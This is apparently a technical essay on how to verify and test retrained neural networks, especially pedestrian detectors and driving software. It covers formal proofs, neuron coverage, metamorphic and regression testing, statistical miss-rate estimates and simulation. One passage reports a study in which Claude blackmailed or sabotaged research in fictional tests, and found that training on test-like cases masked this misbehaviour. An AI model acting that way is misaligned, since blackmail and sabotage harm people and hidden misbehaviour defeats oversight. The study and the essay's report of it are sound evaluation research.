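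In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) reuse the ranges calculated for the old network instead of its splits. Ugare and colleagues describe the method as applying to properties of the last layer of an updated network. In the example, the old analysis showed that both units output numbers between 0 and 1. If an update changed only the last layer, those ranges would still hold, so engineers would only have to redo the final addition.

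*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) proposed another approach, which is to calculate how far the new network's output can differ from the old one's. In the example, simple bounds on the output are 0 to 2 for the old network and 0 to 2.4 for the new one, which on their own allow a difference of up to 2.4. But the input to each unit has changed by only 0.2 times x₁ − x₂, or at most 0.2 in either direction. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each unit's output has also changed by at most 0.2, and y by at most 0.4. The old proof showed that y was at most 1, so the new y is at most 1.4, which is below 1.5. This proof doesn't require engineers to split the new network into cases.

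Teuber and colleagues combined this method with tighter bounds in a tool called VeryDiff. In eight of nine comparisons, VeryDiff was typically more than ten times as fast as earlier tools at proving that two networks' numerical outputs stay within a given distance of each other. They also tested it on networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, after developers had removed some of the networks' weights to save computation. On these networks, it was typically over 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN.

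A team worried about negative flips would prefer to prove that the two networks always choose the same category. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between the networks gave no advantage in proving this, and they showed that the problem is as hard in the worst case as verifying a single network. The claim will also often be false over a large set of inputs, because a tiny change in the scores can change the answer wherever two categories are almost tied. They therefore proposed a weaker property, which requires the networks to agree only when one is sufficiently confident of its answer. VeryDiff proved about four times as many of these weaker claims as α,β-CROWN. The property gives no protection on inputs where the old network was right but unsure, and a detector may well be unsure about a pedestrian in falling snow.

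These comparisons are most useful for updates that should leave behaviour unchanged, such as removing or rounding weights. Retraining a detector on snow pictures is meant to change its answers. Engineers would want the two versions to agree in clear weather and differ in snow, but they cannot define the set of all clear-weather images, just as they cannot define the set of all images of a pedestrian.

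### Where proof is practical

Proof is now practical for small controllers whose inputs are a few physical quantities. The competition's 186 collision-avoidance problems would take at most six hours on one machine, so developers can repeat all of them after every retraining. The new proofs do not depend on the old version, so the number of changed weights does not matter. For the properties they cover, the proofs rule out a failure on any input in the stated range, whatever the operational profile. These properties describe only part of what the system should do, so developers also need to test the rest of its behaviour.

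Engineers can sometimes prove how a whole control system will behave over time, as well as whether a network's individual outputs are correct. One competition task covered control systems described by two to six quantities, such as position and speed. Tools had to determine whether a set of states that a network had marked as safe met the safety limits, and whether the system would stay within that set. The best tools solved all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Another task was to determine whether a small network would keep a simulated drone stable, and two tools solved all 80 problems. Both tasks included a model of how the system moves, so the results apply to a real system only to the extent that the model describes it accurately.

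Reusing an old proof matters less for such small networks, since a new one may take only seconds. It is more useful for medium-sized image classifiers, where it might allow a proof to finish in a few minutes instead of exceeding the time limit. But a two- or threefold speedup helps little when the number of cases doubles with each additional unit the verifier has to split.

No verifier, however fast, can prove that a car's pedestrian detector meets its main requirement, because nobody can state that requirement precisely enough. Its developers can prove that small changes to particular photographs don't change the detector's results, and perhaps that rounding the weights has altered the outputs very little. They have to test the detector to find out how often it misses pedestrians.

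## Testing methods for machine learning components

To test a retrained pedestrian detector, developers need pictures and a way to check whether its output is correct. Both are expensive, because ordinary driving rarely produces the most dangerous situations and people have to label the pictures. Researchers have therefore developed methods to generate test pictures automatically and to check the output without labelling each picture. These methods are good at finding faults, but developers still need labelled examples that represent actual use to estimate how often a network will fail in that use.

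### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, confirmed that structural coverage provides little information about a network. For most of the networks they tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the units, or neurons. They proposed measuring *neuron coverage* instead, which is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. If 40 photographs together activate 600 of a network's 1,000 units, neuron coverage is 60%.

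Pei and colleagues compared a unit that no test has activated to a line of code that no test has run. In their example, a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces has one unit that responds to noses and another that responds to the colour red. If the network mistakes a red nose for a car, testers won't find out until they try a picture of a clown. Tests can reach full coverage without finding this error, because an ordinary face activates the nose unit and a red car activates the red unit.

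Coverage doesn't depend on whether the network's answers are right. For example, a two-unit network that compares two pressure readings reaches 100% coverage with two tests, one with the first reading higher and one with the second higher. If retraining made one unit respond twice as strongly as it should, the same two tests would still give 100%.

Neuron coverage varies a great deal with the threshold and the network. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a small network with 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) found that 100 ordinary road photographs activated 97% of the units in one car-steering network and 25% in another.

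Harel-Canada and colleagues investigated whether tests with higher coverage, meaning tests that activate more of a network's units, are better tests. They took two standard methods of creating *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong, and added an incentive to activate more units. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more errors in only two of 64 comparisons, and it correlated with finding fewer in 33. It also tended to make the images less realistic.

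These results concern deliberately induced errors, which may not resemble the errors a camera network makes in ordinary traffic. The same limitation applies to much of the evidence in favour of coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults earlier work credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search used alongside it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which coverage-driven testing found fewer defects than a direct search for errors.

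NLC, a newer measure introduced in 2023, is based on how widely the units' outputs vary instead of how many units are active. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that extra tests can lower the score. If a unit outputs 10 in one test and −10 in another, the variance is 100. Adding tests in which it outputs 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite is no worse. NLC's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same pictures 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when they have tested enough.

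Kim and colleagues mention a method that measures how many combinations of picture features the tests include, without looking inside the network. This measure has correlated strongly with fault detection. They also point out that test pictures close to the boundary between two answers are valuable even if the current network gets them right, because retraining may move the boundary. In their small experiment with 101 deliberately faulty networks, pictures altered to lie close to a boundary exposed 46 and the original pictures exposed 44.

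Developers can use neuron coverage to check whether their tests leave much of a network inactive, but high coverage is not evidence that the network's outputs are correct or that an update has caused no regressions.

### Metamorphic testing

Testers can sometimes detect an error without knowing the right answer. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. The program should return the same value for *x* and *x* + 2π. A rule like this, about how the outputs for related inputs should compare, is a *metamorphic relation*. In metamorphic testing, testers run the program on an input, alter the input in a known way, run the program again and check whether the relation holds.

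Tian and colleagues built DeepTest, a tool that applies this method to steering. Adding rain to a photograph of a bend, for example, should barely change the steering angle. DeepTest altered road photographs by adding artificial rain or fog, changing the brightness, or blurring, shifting or rotating the picture. The researchers tried it on three networks that had done well in a public competition to steer a car from camera images.

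Requiring exactly the same angle would have caused constant false alarms, since a car can usually follow a road safely at slightly different angles. DeepTest therefore reported an error only if

(human driver's angle − network's angle for the altered picture)² > λ × (network's average squared error on unaltered pictures)

where testers choose λ. Suppose that a network's average squared error on ordinary pictures is 4, which corresponds to a typical error of 2 degrees. With λ set to 5, the squared error on an altered picture can reach 20, or about 4.5 degrees, before DeepTest reports it. This version of the relation does need a label, the human driver's angle, but one label serves for every altered copy of the picture.

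With the tolerance λ set to 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. Tian and colleagues checked them by eye and judged 130, or about 2%, to be false alarms, though they acknowledge that this judgement was subjective. One network's behaviour in artificial fog accounted for 4,112 of the errors. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced the number of errors reported for rain from 6,133 to 63. Testers can use such counts to compare two versions under the same settings, but cannot treat them as failure rates.

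False alarms arise when an alteration changes the right answer. If a photograph is rotated by 30 degrees, the correct steering angle may no longer be the one the human driver chose. For simple alterations such as rotation and blurring, Tian and colleagues reduced false alarms by leaving out any setting that raised the network's average error too far. But the error can also rise because the network handles blurred photographs badly, and the filter may then remove the tests that would have revealed this fault.

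Passing these tests shows only that a network's output is stable under the particular alterations tested. If testers compared only the outputs for the original and altered images, without checking them against a human driver's steering angle, a network that always steered straight ahead would pass every rain test. Artificial rain may also lack features of real rain, such as drops on the lens or reflections from the road.

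### Comparing the old and new versions

In *differential testing*, testers give the same input to two or more programs and look for disagreements. Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, did this with three networks for each task. It started from a picture that all three classified alike and calculated how changing each pixel would affect their scores. It then adjusted the picture step by step to lower one network's score for the agreed category while keeping the others' high, and to activate units that no earlier test had activated. It allowed only plausible changes, such as a uniform change in brightness or small black patches that resembled dirt on a lens.

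DeepXplore took about a second on a laptop, on average, to find an input that caused an error. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left when shown a photograph of a road, but turned right, towards the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker copy. The method cannot detect a mistake shared by all the networks it compares.

After an update, testers can compare the new version's outputs with the old version's, but a difference is not necessarily an error. For example, a detector retrained on pictures of snow should disagree with the old version in snow. *RiskBlend* (2026) therefore counts only negative flips as regressions. These are inputs that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

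Comparing versions can still save a lot of labelling, because the two versions must disagree on every negative flip. The earlier example of 10,000 inputs had 200 negative flips and 300 positive ones. If each input has only two possible answers, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", the versions disagree on exactly 500 inputs. Testers who label those 500 will find all 200 negative flips without labelling the other 9,500.

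The same reasoning limits P(broken), the probability of a regression, before anyone labels a picture. Suppose the two versions disagree on 300 of a million random pictures from real driving. The rate of negative flips in the million is then at most 3 in 10,000, and labelling the 300 would show how much lower it is. This can make a strict limit on regressions practical, though it gives no information about the pictures that both versions get wrong.

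If there are too many disagreements to label, testers can start with the inputs most likely to reveal regressions. RiskBlend ranks inputs this way by combining several warning signs. Sheng and Lu found no single sign that worked well on every task they tried with language models, so developers should check on their own data that a ranking does better than chance.

Recorded pictures may not include the situation that the new version gets wrong. DRFuzz, the tool introduced in *Regression Fuzzing for Deep Learning Systems* (2023), searches for new inputs that cause regressions. As *DiffGAN* (2024) describes it, the search works roughly like this:

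1. Start from a set of existing inputs, called seeds.
2. Alter a seed using one of several mutation rules.
3. Run both versions on the result, and keep it if the old version is right and the new one is wrong.
4. Repeat, favouring the rules that are more likely to make the versions disagree.

The search can identify the correct version only by assuming that the alteration did not change the correct answer, so it can produce the same false alarms as metamorphic testing.

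The DiffGAN paper compares its tool, DiffGAN, with DRFuzz and DFlare. DiffGAN and DRFuzz both produced significantly more varied inputs than DFlare. Variety matters because a thousand near-copies of one failing picture may all expose the same fault.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues combined a search of this kind with metamorphic testing in a tool called CoCoMagic, which tests a complete driving system in a simulator. Suppose that adding rain to a scene shifts the old version's path by 0.2 metres and the new version's by 1.5 metres. The new version is much more sensitive to rain, and testers can treat this as a warning without having to define a single correct path. CoCoMagic searches for scenes and alterations that maximize this difference.

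CoCoMagic's search keeps one collection of scenes and another of alterations, and combines them. It retains and modifies the pairs that produce the largest differences in behaviour between the two versions. It starts from scenes based on real operation and penalises scenes that differ too much from these. CoCoMagic then derives simple rules that describe when the two versions behave differently. These might show developers, for example, that most of the differences involve rain and a nearby cyclist. In tests on a driving system called Interfuser, CoCoMagic found a larger number of distinct, severe differences than the simpler searches the researchers compared it with.

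*One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a regression check for world models, which are networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop. Their test results can change with settings such as the number of video frames they receive, so the check runs each test under several settings and reports a regression if the new version passes under fewer of them than the old one did. The paper treats a reported regression as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault. The check also keeps every individual result, because a test can pass under three of four settings both before and after an update even though it now fails under one where it used to pass and passes under one where it used to fail.

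A search is designed to find regressions, so finding many does not mean that they are common in use. It might find 1,000 failing pictures in an hour, all with a pattern of shadows that no camera on the road will record. Finding none is some reassurance if the same search has found regressions in other updates, but it does not bound P(broken).

### Estimating how often the network fails

To estimate a failure probability, testers need inputs that represent the operational profile. Suppose they choose 10,000 encounters with pedestrians at random from a fleet's recordings, label them and find that the detector missed 40. The estimated miss rate is 0.4%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, so they should also calculate an interval. For a failure rate *p* measured in *n* independent tests, an approximate 95% interval is

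*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which in this case runs from about 0.28% to 0.52%. (If there are very few failures, testers need other formulas, such as the zero-failure rule.) The tests have to be separate encounters, not successive frames from the same one.

A purely random sample contains few examples of rare situations. Testers can instead collect extra examples of them, measure the miss rate in each group separately and then weight each rate by that group's share of real use. The table gives made-up results for the snow update:

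| Pedestrians | Share of real encounters | Tests | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On foot, clear weather | 90% | 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 60 (0.6%) |
| On foot, snow | 9% | 5,000 | 250 (5.0%) | 100 (2.0%) |
| In a wheelchair, any weather | 1% | 5,000 | 50 (1.0%) | 150 (3.0%) |

The weighted miss rates are:

Old version: 0.90 × 1.0% + 0.09 × 5.0% + 0.01 × 1.0% = 1.36%

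New version: 0.90 × 0.6% + 0.09 × 2.0% + 0.01 × 3.0% = 0.75%

The new version misses just over half as many pedestrians overall as the old one, and its 95% interval of 0.61% to 0.89% is well below the old rate. But it misses wheelchair users three times as often. Chance does not plausibly explain this increase, because the interval for this group rose from 0.7–1.3% to 2.5–3.5%. The increase barely affects the overall rate because wheelchair users account for only 1% of encounters.

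The extra examples made the problem visible. A purely random sample of 20,000 encounters would have included about 200 wheelchair users. The old version would have missed about two of them and the new version about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Developers therefore need to set limits for the average and for each group at particular risk before they see the results. Suppose they require a miss rate of at most 1% overall and 2% in every group. The new version meets the overall limit but fails because its miss rate for wheelchair users is above 2%. The old version fails too, so the developers would have to retrain again. A cautious tester would compare the limit with the top of each interval instead of the estimate, and would find that the new version also fails in snow.

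Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate in one group is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a miss, so 50 groups would need about 150,000 labelled examples. If each comparison also has a 5% false alarm rate, two or three of the 50 groups will, on average, seem to get worse by chance even if the update has harmed none of them. Testers can collect more examples for the groups that seem worse and check again.

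Weighting also lets a company reuse test results when the operational profile changes. If it expands to a city where 30% of encounters are with people on foot in snow, it can recalculate the new version's estimated miss rate, which rises from 0.75% to about 1.04%, without running new tests. The calculation assumes that the city's snow looks like the snow in the test pictures. The choice of groups also matters, because if testers count crouching children with everyone else on foot, the table will not show whether the detector often misses them. Weighting also cannot correct for situations that are missing from the pictures.

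### When developers train against the tests

In ordinary software, developers who fix a fault usually keep the test that exposed it and run it on every later version. When a neural network misses a pedestrian in an image, the obvious fix is to add that image, or others like it, to the training data. The image then becomes a poor test, because the network may have learned to handle it without getting better at detecting pedestrians in general.

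*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Anthropic's language model Claude. The tests placed the model in fictional situations where it could achieve a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. The researchers generated similar situations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with more of these examples.

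But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. They also trained the model to advise *users* who faced ethical dilemmas, a task much less like the tests. This matched the best test results with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model did better in an audit.

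Testing image networks can present the same problem as testing Claude's behaviour in a moral dilemma. Tian and colleagues retrained one of their steering networks on pictures with artificial fog and rain. On other pictures with the same artificial fog, its average squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10. The network had learned to cope with that fog effect, but the result does not show how much better it would steer in real fog.

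A test set can also lose value if developers use its scores to choose between versions, even if they never train on it. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that all have a true miss rate of 1%, and tests each on the same 10,000 pictures. Each should miss about 100, but chance will make some look better than others. If their misses are independent, the best of the 20 will typically miss only about 81. The team picks that network and reports a miss rate of 0.8%, but on new pictures it would probably miss about 1%, like the others.

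The simplest remedy is a *held-out* test set, which developers do not use for training or for choosing between versions. If the team in this example ran only the winning network on 10,000 held-out pictures, the expected number of misses would be 100, and the result would be an unbiased estimate. Repeated use weakens this protection, because a team that tries one network after another on the held-out set until one passes is again selecting for luck, even if it sees only the scores.

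Testers can avoid overfitting to the test suite by collecting fresh pictures after the developers have frozen the weights, since nobody can have tuned the network to pictures that did not yet exist. Fresh pictures also reflect current traffic. If a detector misses 0.8% of pedestrians in the old suite and 1.2% in a large fresh sample, either the developers have overfitted to the suite or conditions have changed, and both are reasons not to rely on the old figure. Afterwards, the developers can add the fresh pictures to their suite, but the next version will need another sample. The main drawback is the cost of labelling.

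Independent testers are also useful, because developers tend to overlook the same situations in their tests as in their training data. A separate team can choose its own situations, write its own labelling rules and withhold its pictures from the developers. The team is less independent if it works from the developers' list of situations or buys its data from the same supplier. Testers don't always have to come from outside the organization. Anthropic's own audits revealed the problem with Claude, and they helped because they differed from the cases used in training.

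The old suite is still worth running. If a network fails on a picture it was trained to handle, something has probably gone wrong in the retraining.

### Choosing tests for an update

The methods differ in how they decide whether an answer is right, in what they cost and in what a good result allows developers to claim:

| Method | Oracle | Main costs | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
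| Neuron coverage | None, because it does not check answers | Running the network and recording its units | The tests activated most of the units |
| Metamorphic testing | A relation between outputs, sometimes with the original label | Designing realistic alterations and reviewing false alarms | The network is stable under these alterations |
| Comparing versions on recorded inputs | Labels, but only where the versions disagree | Running both versions and labelling the disagreements | P(broken) is below a stated limit, if the inputs are a random sample of real use |
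| Searching for regressions | The seed's label or a metamorphic relation | Computing time and checking that the inputs are realistic | This search found no regressions |
| Statistical testing | A label for every input | Collecting and labelling a representative sample, with enough examples of each group | The failure probability is below a stated limit for a stated operational profile |

After retraining a detector on snow pictures, developers can begin with metamorphic tests and a comparison of the two versions on recorded driving, since both need little labelling. They can then search for regressions that did not show up in the recordings. If any of these tests reveals a serious problem, the developers will probably retrain the network, so it makes sense to run them before paying for a large labelled sample. The statistical test should come last, on the exact weights that the company intends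 to release. If the network fails and the developers retrain it on the pictures from that sample, they will need a fresh sample for the next statistical test.

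## Simulation and replay of recorded operation

Testing a detector on labelled pictures shows whether it finds pedestrians, but not what happens to the car afterwards. Braking changes the car's position, and therefore what its cameras see next. Developers also need to test the whole changed system over time, and recordings of real driving let them do this without putting anyone at risk.

In *open-loop replay*, developers feed recorded sensor data to the new software and compare its commands with what the original driver or software did. The new commands don't affect the recording. In *closed-loop simulation*, a simulator moves the car as the new software commands, generates sensor data for its new position, and usually lets other road users react. Some simulators combine the two. In *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, the tested car receives simulated sensor data while other road users repeat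 their recorded movements.

### One braking event, replayed three ways

Suppose a car running the old version was travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The car drove past a pedestrian standing at the kerb, and the pedestrian stayed there. On the same recording, the new version commands hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, which would stop the car in 2.5 seconds.

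In open-loop replay, if the new version brakes where the old one did not, the next recorded frame still shows the car travelling at full speed. Developers learn only that the two versions disagree. They can infer little from the new version's later commands, because those commands respond to a situation that braking would have changed.

If the simulator moves the tested car but replays the recorded traffic, the tested car stops and the car behind keeps going, hitting it after about 2.6 seconds. The simulator reports a crash only because the driver behind had no reason to brake when the traffic was recorded.

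In closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic, the driver behind brakes too. A driver who reacts after one second and brakes equally hard stops five metres short. One who takes 1.5 seconds hits the stopped car at about 12 mph. The result now depends on how the simulator models human drivers, which may be wrong, but the simulation does test the relevant question of whether a driver who can react would still collide.

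Open-loop replay can also hide dangerous errors. If the new version steered slightly too far left in every frame, the car would drift left on a real road, but not in the replay, because each frame was recorded from a car that the original driver kept in the middle of the lane.

In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four driving systems and found that, compared with simulated traffic that reacts to the tested car, replaying recorded traffic inflated collision rates but undercounted the collisions that the car caused. Their reactive traffic includes extra vehicles to keep at least five moving nearby at all times, which may partly explain the undercounting.

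Open-loop scores can also rank systems wrongly. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven driving systems. The usual open-loop score, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance. The system with the best open-loop score had the second-worst closed-loop score. They also cite a simple network that matched the best open-loop results using only the car's own speed and acceleration.

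A newer open-loop score, which checks whether the planned path causes a collision, leaves the road or makes too little progress, did much better. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with closed-loop performance was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. But the system with the best collision score fell from third place to fifth in closed-loop tests, because those tests also penalise slow driving. A team assessing safety should therefore count collisions separately.

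Wang and colleagues also cite research by Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failure rates as the amount of training data and computation changed within one family of designs. The relationship did not hold between different designs. Retraining usually keeps the same design, so open-loop scores may be a better guide to an update than to a choice between unrelated systems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still recommends using at least one open-loop and one closed-loop measure.

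### Running the new version silently

In *shadow mode*, the new version runs alongside the old one on vehicles in service. It receives the same live data and records what it would have done, but only the old version drives. This is like open-loop replay, but with live data instead of recordings. Shadow mode covers current traffic in its true proportions, and if the new version runs on the vehicle's own computer, it can expose missed deadlines that a test on a faster machine would hide.

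Shadow mode works well for outputs whose correctness doesn't depend on which version is driving. If the new detector misses a pedestrian ten metres away, that is an error whatever the car does next. Developers can collect disagreements between the two versions over millions of miles and label only those, as they would with recorded images.

But shadow mode cannot show the results of actions that the car never took. In the braking example, the new version would request the brakes, but the old version would drive past the pedestrian, so the recording would not show whether the driver behind could have stopped. Recording more such requests would not reveal how many would have led to a crash if the car had braked. Developers can recreate those moments in a closed-loop simulator, but the results then depend on the simulator.

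### Waymo's tests before a release

Waymo has published more about its simulations than most companies. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and found 72 that they could simulate. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that the work was for Waymo. In the simulations, the researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software.

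If the original driver had been speeding, Waymo's car, which keeps to the speed limit, would reach the junction later and might miss the other vehicle by luck. The researchers therefore chose the Waymo car's starting point so that the two would still collide if neither took evasive action. They also assumed that the other driver would not react, which usually makes a crash harder to avoid. They ran each simulation five times and reported the worst result.

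In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had led to the crash, and it avoided every crash. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle hit the software-driven vehicle from behind, were unchanged.

The perfect score is less surprising given that many of these crashes began when a driver ran a red light, drifted out of lane or turned across traffic. The study is good evidence that the software avoids some deadly human mistakes, but it cannot reveal mistakes that only the software would make, because every scenario came from a human crash.

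Waymo's regular collision-avoidance tests use a more demanding benchmark than the drivers in those crashes. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the danger. The model takes a realistic time to respond, then brakes, swerves left or swerves right, whichever gives the best result. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the reconstructed fatal crashes, reports that Waymo's software removed 93% of the serious-injury risk in 16 conflicts, compared with 84% for the model.

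Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran its software through more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user does something surprising. It divided the scenarios into 35 groups and required the software to do at least as well as the model driver in each group, on both total collisions and collisions likely to cause serious injury, so good results with cars could not make up for bad results with pedestrians. The tests did not cover failures such as a broken sensor, which Waymo assesses separately.

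The suite also showed an apparent regression in one group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing, where the new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The previous release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the new behavior more cautious, and the release still met its criteria, so the company did no further testing.

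That decision may have been right, but the case shows a weakness in the benchmark. The change in the car's behaviour also changed when the model driver began its evasive action, so the two releases were not measured against quite the same benchmark. An update that got the car into worse positions could still pass, because the model driver could crash more often from those positions too. Comparing the two releases directly, as Waymo also did, helps to reveal this problem.

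*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how these tests contribute to Waymo's decision to approve a release. Waymo uses 12 criteria, including cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules and the collision-avoidance tests. The criterion closest to a failure rate is the predicted number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity. Waymo calculates this from real and simulated collisions, including simulations of what might have happened after a near miss. It then compares the prediction with a human benchmark and with earlier releases.

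Some of the data comes from previous versions that Waymo considers still relevant. This resembles a no-worse-than claim, except that Waymo relies on expert judgement and does not publish a figure for its confidence. The paper shows outsiders what Waymo checks, but it gives no numerical targets and no formula for combining the 12 criteria, so they cannot tell how well a release has to perform.

### Making rare crashes common

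A simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic wastes most of its time on uneventful driving. In *importance sampling*, testers make dangerous events much more common than they really are, then give each crash a smaller weight to correct for this. If *P*(*x*) is the real probability of a scenario *x* and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the simulator, the estimate from *n* runs is

crash probability ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum, over all runs that crash, of *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

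Suppose that another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and that the software crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash probability is one in a million per trip, so testers would need about 100 million ordinary simulated trips to see 100 crashes. If they put a sharp cut-in into half of all runs instead, each of those crashes gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, they would expect 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, and the estimate would be

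100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001

which is correct, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

Testers may, however, concentrate on the wrong events. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes a crash on one ordinary trip in a million, doubling the true crash probability. Only 10,000 of the runs are ordinary trips, so there is a 99% chance that none reveals the fault and the estimate is about half the true value. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single crash with a weight of about 2 makes the estimate roughly 50 times too high. The method is right on average, but a tester who runs it once will usually miss the regression. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the choice of simulated probabilities as the critical part of the method.

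Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, trained a neural network to make that choice. It controls the other cars, which mostly drive normally but sometimes make a dangerous move. The researchers rewarded it for making the final estimate more precise, rather than simply for causing crashes. They trained it only on critical moments, discarding more than 99% of the time steps. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

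| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

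The evidence for the thousandfold gain is strong. On the first highway, the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, and the weighted results matched those tests on crash rates, crash types and impact speeds. They then tested a second driving model in the same trained traffic, with no adjustments, and again needed about 1,000 times fewer tests. This is promising for testing updates, but the traffic might not expose a new kind of fault.

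The gain of more than 100,000 times on the tracks is harder to check, because nobody could run 25 million track tests for comparison. In those experiments, a real Lincoln car running open-source driving software interacted with virtual vehicles, so the results provide little evidence about whether its sensors would detect real ones. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road, but not the weather. Their method reduces the number of tests needed, but it cannot correct errors in the simulator.

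### How closely simulators match reality

The difference between a simulated result and its real counterpart is known as the *reality gap*. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes it from random variation between repeated runs, which can make the gap harder to measure. One cause is unrealistic sensor data. The AETHER simulator reconstructs a street in three dimensions from a recorded drive and uses a neural network to repair blurred or missing parts of the images. Li and colleagues ran two driving systems on real and simulated images and measured how well they detected objects, on a scale from 0 to 1:

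| Images | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.380 | 0.202 |
| Simulated, from the recorded position | 0.265 | 0.170 |
| Simulated, from three metres to the side | 0.242 | 0.149 |

AETHER scored highest of the seven simulation methods compared, but UniAD lost 30% of its detection score even from the recorded position. The effect on driving was smaller. The paths the systems planned from real and simulated images differed by about 0.4 metres on average.

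The images become less reliable as the car moves away from the recorded route. AETHER therefore marks each moment of a simulation as trusted or untrusted, depending on how far the car has moved sideways and turned from that route. A crash at an untrusted moment may be caused by simulator error. The marking is useful after an update, because a new version that behaves very differently will tend to take the car where the simulator is least accurate.

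Models of human behaviour have a similar weakness. In AETHER, a formula fitted to recordings of real crossings determines when pedestrians step into the road. Those recordings contained few cases of a vehicle giving way, so the researchers had to assume how much that would encourage a pedestrian to cross. If an update makes a car give way more often, its simulated results will depend heavily on this assumption.

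Waabi, a self-driving vehicle company, argues that the most direct test of a simulator's realism is to compare how its system drives in the same scenario on a real road and in simulation. Comparing overall statistics is weaker evidence because a car could brake hard ten times in both settings but for different reasons, such as a pedestrian on the road and a shadow in the simulator. In March 2025, Waabi announced a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator. Even with a score that high, the simulator could be very inaccurate in emergencies, because emergencies make up such a small part of driving.

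Waymo checks its simulator on a test track. Before each launch of driverless service, it repeats about 70 scenarios with a real car and soft pedestrian and cyclist dummies. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most cases the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one. Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator's collision counts are conservative. But these tests are practical only with soft targets, so they provide less evidence about high-speed crashes between cars.

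Tests in a realistic simulator can still omit important situations. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken control and found that its test suite did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. Nearly half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added scenarios to cover the gaps, but a later review could reveal more.

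Even a suite with every type of scenario may not match the operational profile. Waymo found that crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler. Waymo does not weight the scenarios in its suite by how common they are, and it deliberately concentrates on cases that are neither very easy nor impossible. The share of scenarios that end in a collision is therefore not an estimate of the crash rate on the road.

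### Comparing versions and estimating failure rates

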